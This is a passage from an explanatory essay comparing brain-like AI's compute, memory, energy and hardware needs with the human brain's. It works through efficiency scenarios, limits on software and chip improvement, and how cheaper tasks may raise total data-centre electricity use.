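| Training compute | Estimate: about 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceiling | Estimate for a brain-like design, no guide for an emulation | No guide |
| Data | Estimate: one upbringing | Ceiling | Estimate for a brain-like design, no guide for an emulation | No guide |
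| Energy | Floor: 10 to 20 watts | Ceiling in the long run | Floor on present chips | No guide |
| Hardware | About one data-centre chip, later neuromorphic chips | Computers people already own | One chip for a brain-like design, a supercomputer for an emulation | Large data centres for training |

An emulation would need little training because it copies what a particular brain has already learned, but simulating any biological detail that a more abstract design could leave out would increase the compute needed to run it.

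The second and fourth views can both be right, because they concern different machines. The ceilings in the second column apply to the best program anyone could write, which might come long after the first one that works. Developers using general methods might reach human-level performance with far more training compute than a brain uses in a lifetime, then spend decades reducing it. Today's language models fit the fourth column best, since they need far more training data than a person but may need less compute to run.

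The first view also allows early machines to use more power than its column suggests. Cannell agrees that they could use far more than a brain does and still be worth running.

### If the algorithm is 100 times better or worse

Suppose the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a company wants a machine that thinks as well and as fast as a person. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, put present chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 100 watts. If renting a data-centre chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs $2 an hour, the three cases look like this:

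| Algorithm compared with the brain's | Running compute | Hardware | Power | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times better | 10¹³ FLOP/s | An eighth of an RTX 4090 | 1 watt | 2 cents |
| Equal | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | One data-centre chip | 100 watts | $2 |
| 100 times worse | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 data-centre chips | 10 kilowatts | $200 |

In the first case, the machine uses less power than the brain. In the last, it costs more per hour than most professionals, so a company would use it only for especially valuable work or work that people can't do. The power figures are optimistic for older hardware. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts while performing about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

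Memory could change these results more than the algorithm's arithmetic does. At one byte per synapse, the machine would need 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. At Byrnes's limit of 100 gigabytes, two H100s would be enough.

The estimate of the brain's own computation is also uncertain. Carlsmith's range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so an algorithm whose computing needs are within a factor of 100 of the brain's could require anything from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A cheap phone can perform 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while 10¹⁹ would take 10,000 data-centre chips.

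Training differs because a company can spread it over many chips. A brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in about 30 years. One data-centre chip would take the same 30 years to do that much computation, but 1,000 chips would finish in under 12 days if they could work together at full speed. If the algorithm needed 100 times as much computation, 100,000 chips could still finish in under 12 days on the same condition.

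### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate how far software could improve before it reached physical limits. They started by comparing the compute a human uses to learn over a lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP, with the compute needed to train GPT-6, which did not yet exist. They put the latter at 10²⁹ FLOP by assuming that training compute would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6's computation turned out to be about as useful as a brain's, its training would still have taken 100,000 times as much compute as a human's learning, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

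They then considered how much better a learner could be than a brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of what they study is poorly chosen. Evolution searched blindly, brains have to satisfy biological constraints, and people have to cooperate through language. The large differences between individuals also suggest that the average brain is far from the limit. Citing forthcoming work by Davidson, they estimated that these factors add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

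They call this a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The first step rests on a guess about GPT-6's training. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have given a gap of less than three orders of magnitude instead of five. The second step matters more because its assumption contradicts the first view. Cannell thinks the brain's learning algorithm is already close to the best, although he might accept that a brain could learn much more from better lessons.

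The midpoint is also hard to interpret as a reduction in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Five of the 13 orders of magnitude would make software as efficient as the brain, and the other eight would reduce a lifetime's learning to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one data-centre chip can do in ten seconds. It seems more plausible that much of the gain would go towards machines that learn far more than any person could, and little of it towards fitting a lifetime's learning into ten seconds.

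The physical limit for chips is easier to calculate. Landauer's limit allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude beyond present chips. They expect present chip technology to achieve only about two of those orders of magnitude. If Cannell is right that reliable conventional computers need 50 times Landauer's minimum energy, the possible improvement falls from 6.5 orders of magnitude to a little under five. Reversible computers could in principle go beyond either limit.

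### Cheaper tasks and total demand

A machine that uses less computation for each task may still lead people to use more computation overall. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. Suppose a better algorithm cuts the energy for a task to a hundredth. Total energy use falls by 70% if people then run 30 times as many tasks, but rises tenfold if they run 1,000 times as many.

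AI developers have behaved this way with training. Their algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, so they could have kept the same rate of progress with fewer chips. Instead, they increased the computation in their largest training runs 3.6-fold a year and built more capable models.

The price of some tasks has fallen even faster. ARC Prize estimated that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model cost about $4,500 per puzzle when it scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents per puzzle, almost 9,000 times less. This is an extreme case, since developers had worked hard on a well-known test and the o3 preview had made many attempts at each puzzle. Prices also include profits and discounts, so they only roughly indicate how much computation or energy a task uses.

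Electricity use rose over the same period. According to the International Energy Agency, the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and about 485 in 2025, an increase of 17%. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI used 10–20% of data centres' electricity, or 0.1–0.3% of the world's. They thought AI's use could grow 100-fold without any increase in the total supply, though AI would then use 10–30% of all electricity.

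At 20 watts each, 8.2 billion human brains use about 1,440 terawatt-hours a year, three times the 485 terawatt-hours that all data centres used in 2025. The data centres' average power was 55 gigawatts, which could run about 550 million machines that thought like people if each used 100 watts and none of the power went to cooling. An algorithm 100 times less efficient would reduce that number to 5.5 million, and one 100 times more efficient would raise it to 55 billion.

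We can't predict from the brain's resource use how many of these machines people would want. If a company replaced 1,000 employees with 1,000 machines and stopped there, a more efficient algorithm would reduce its electricity bill. But the company could also use the savings to run 100,000 machines, which could test many more product designs or repeatedly check every line of its software. It would stop adding machines when another machine's work was no longer worth its cost, or when it couldn't get more chips or power.
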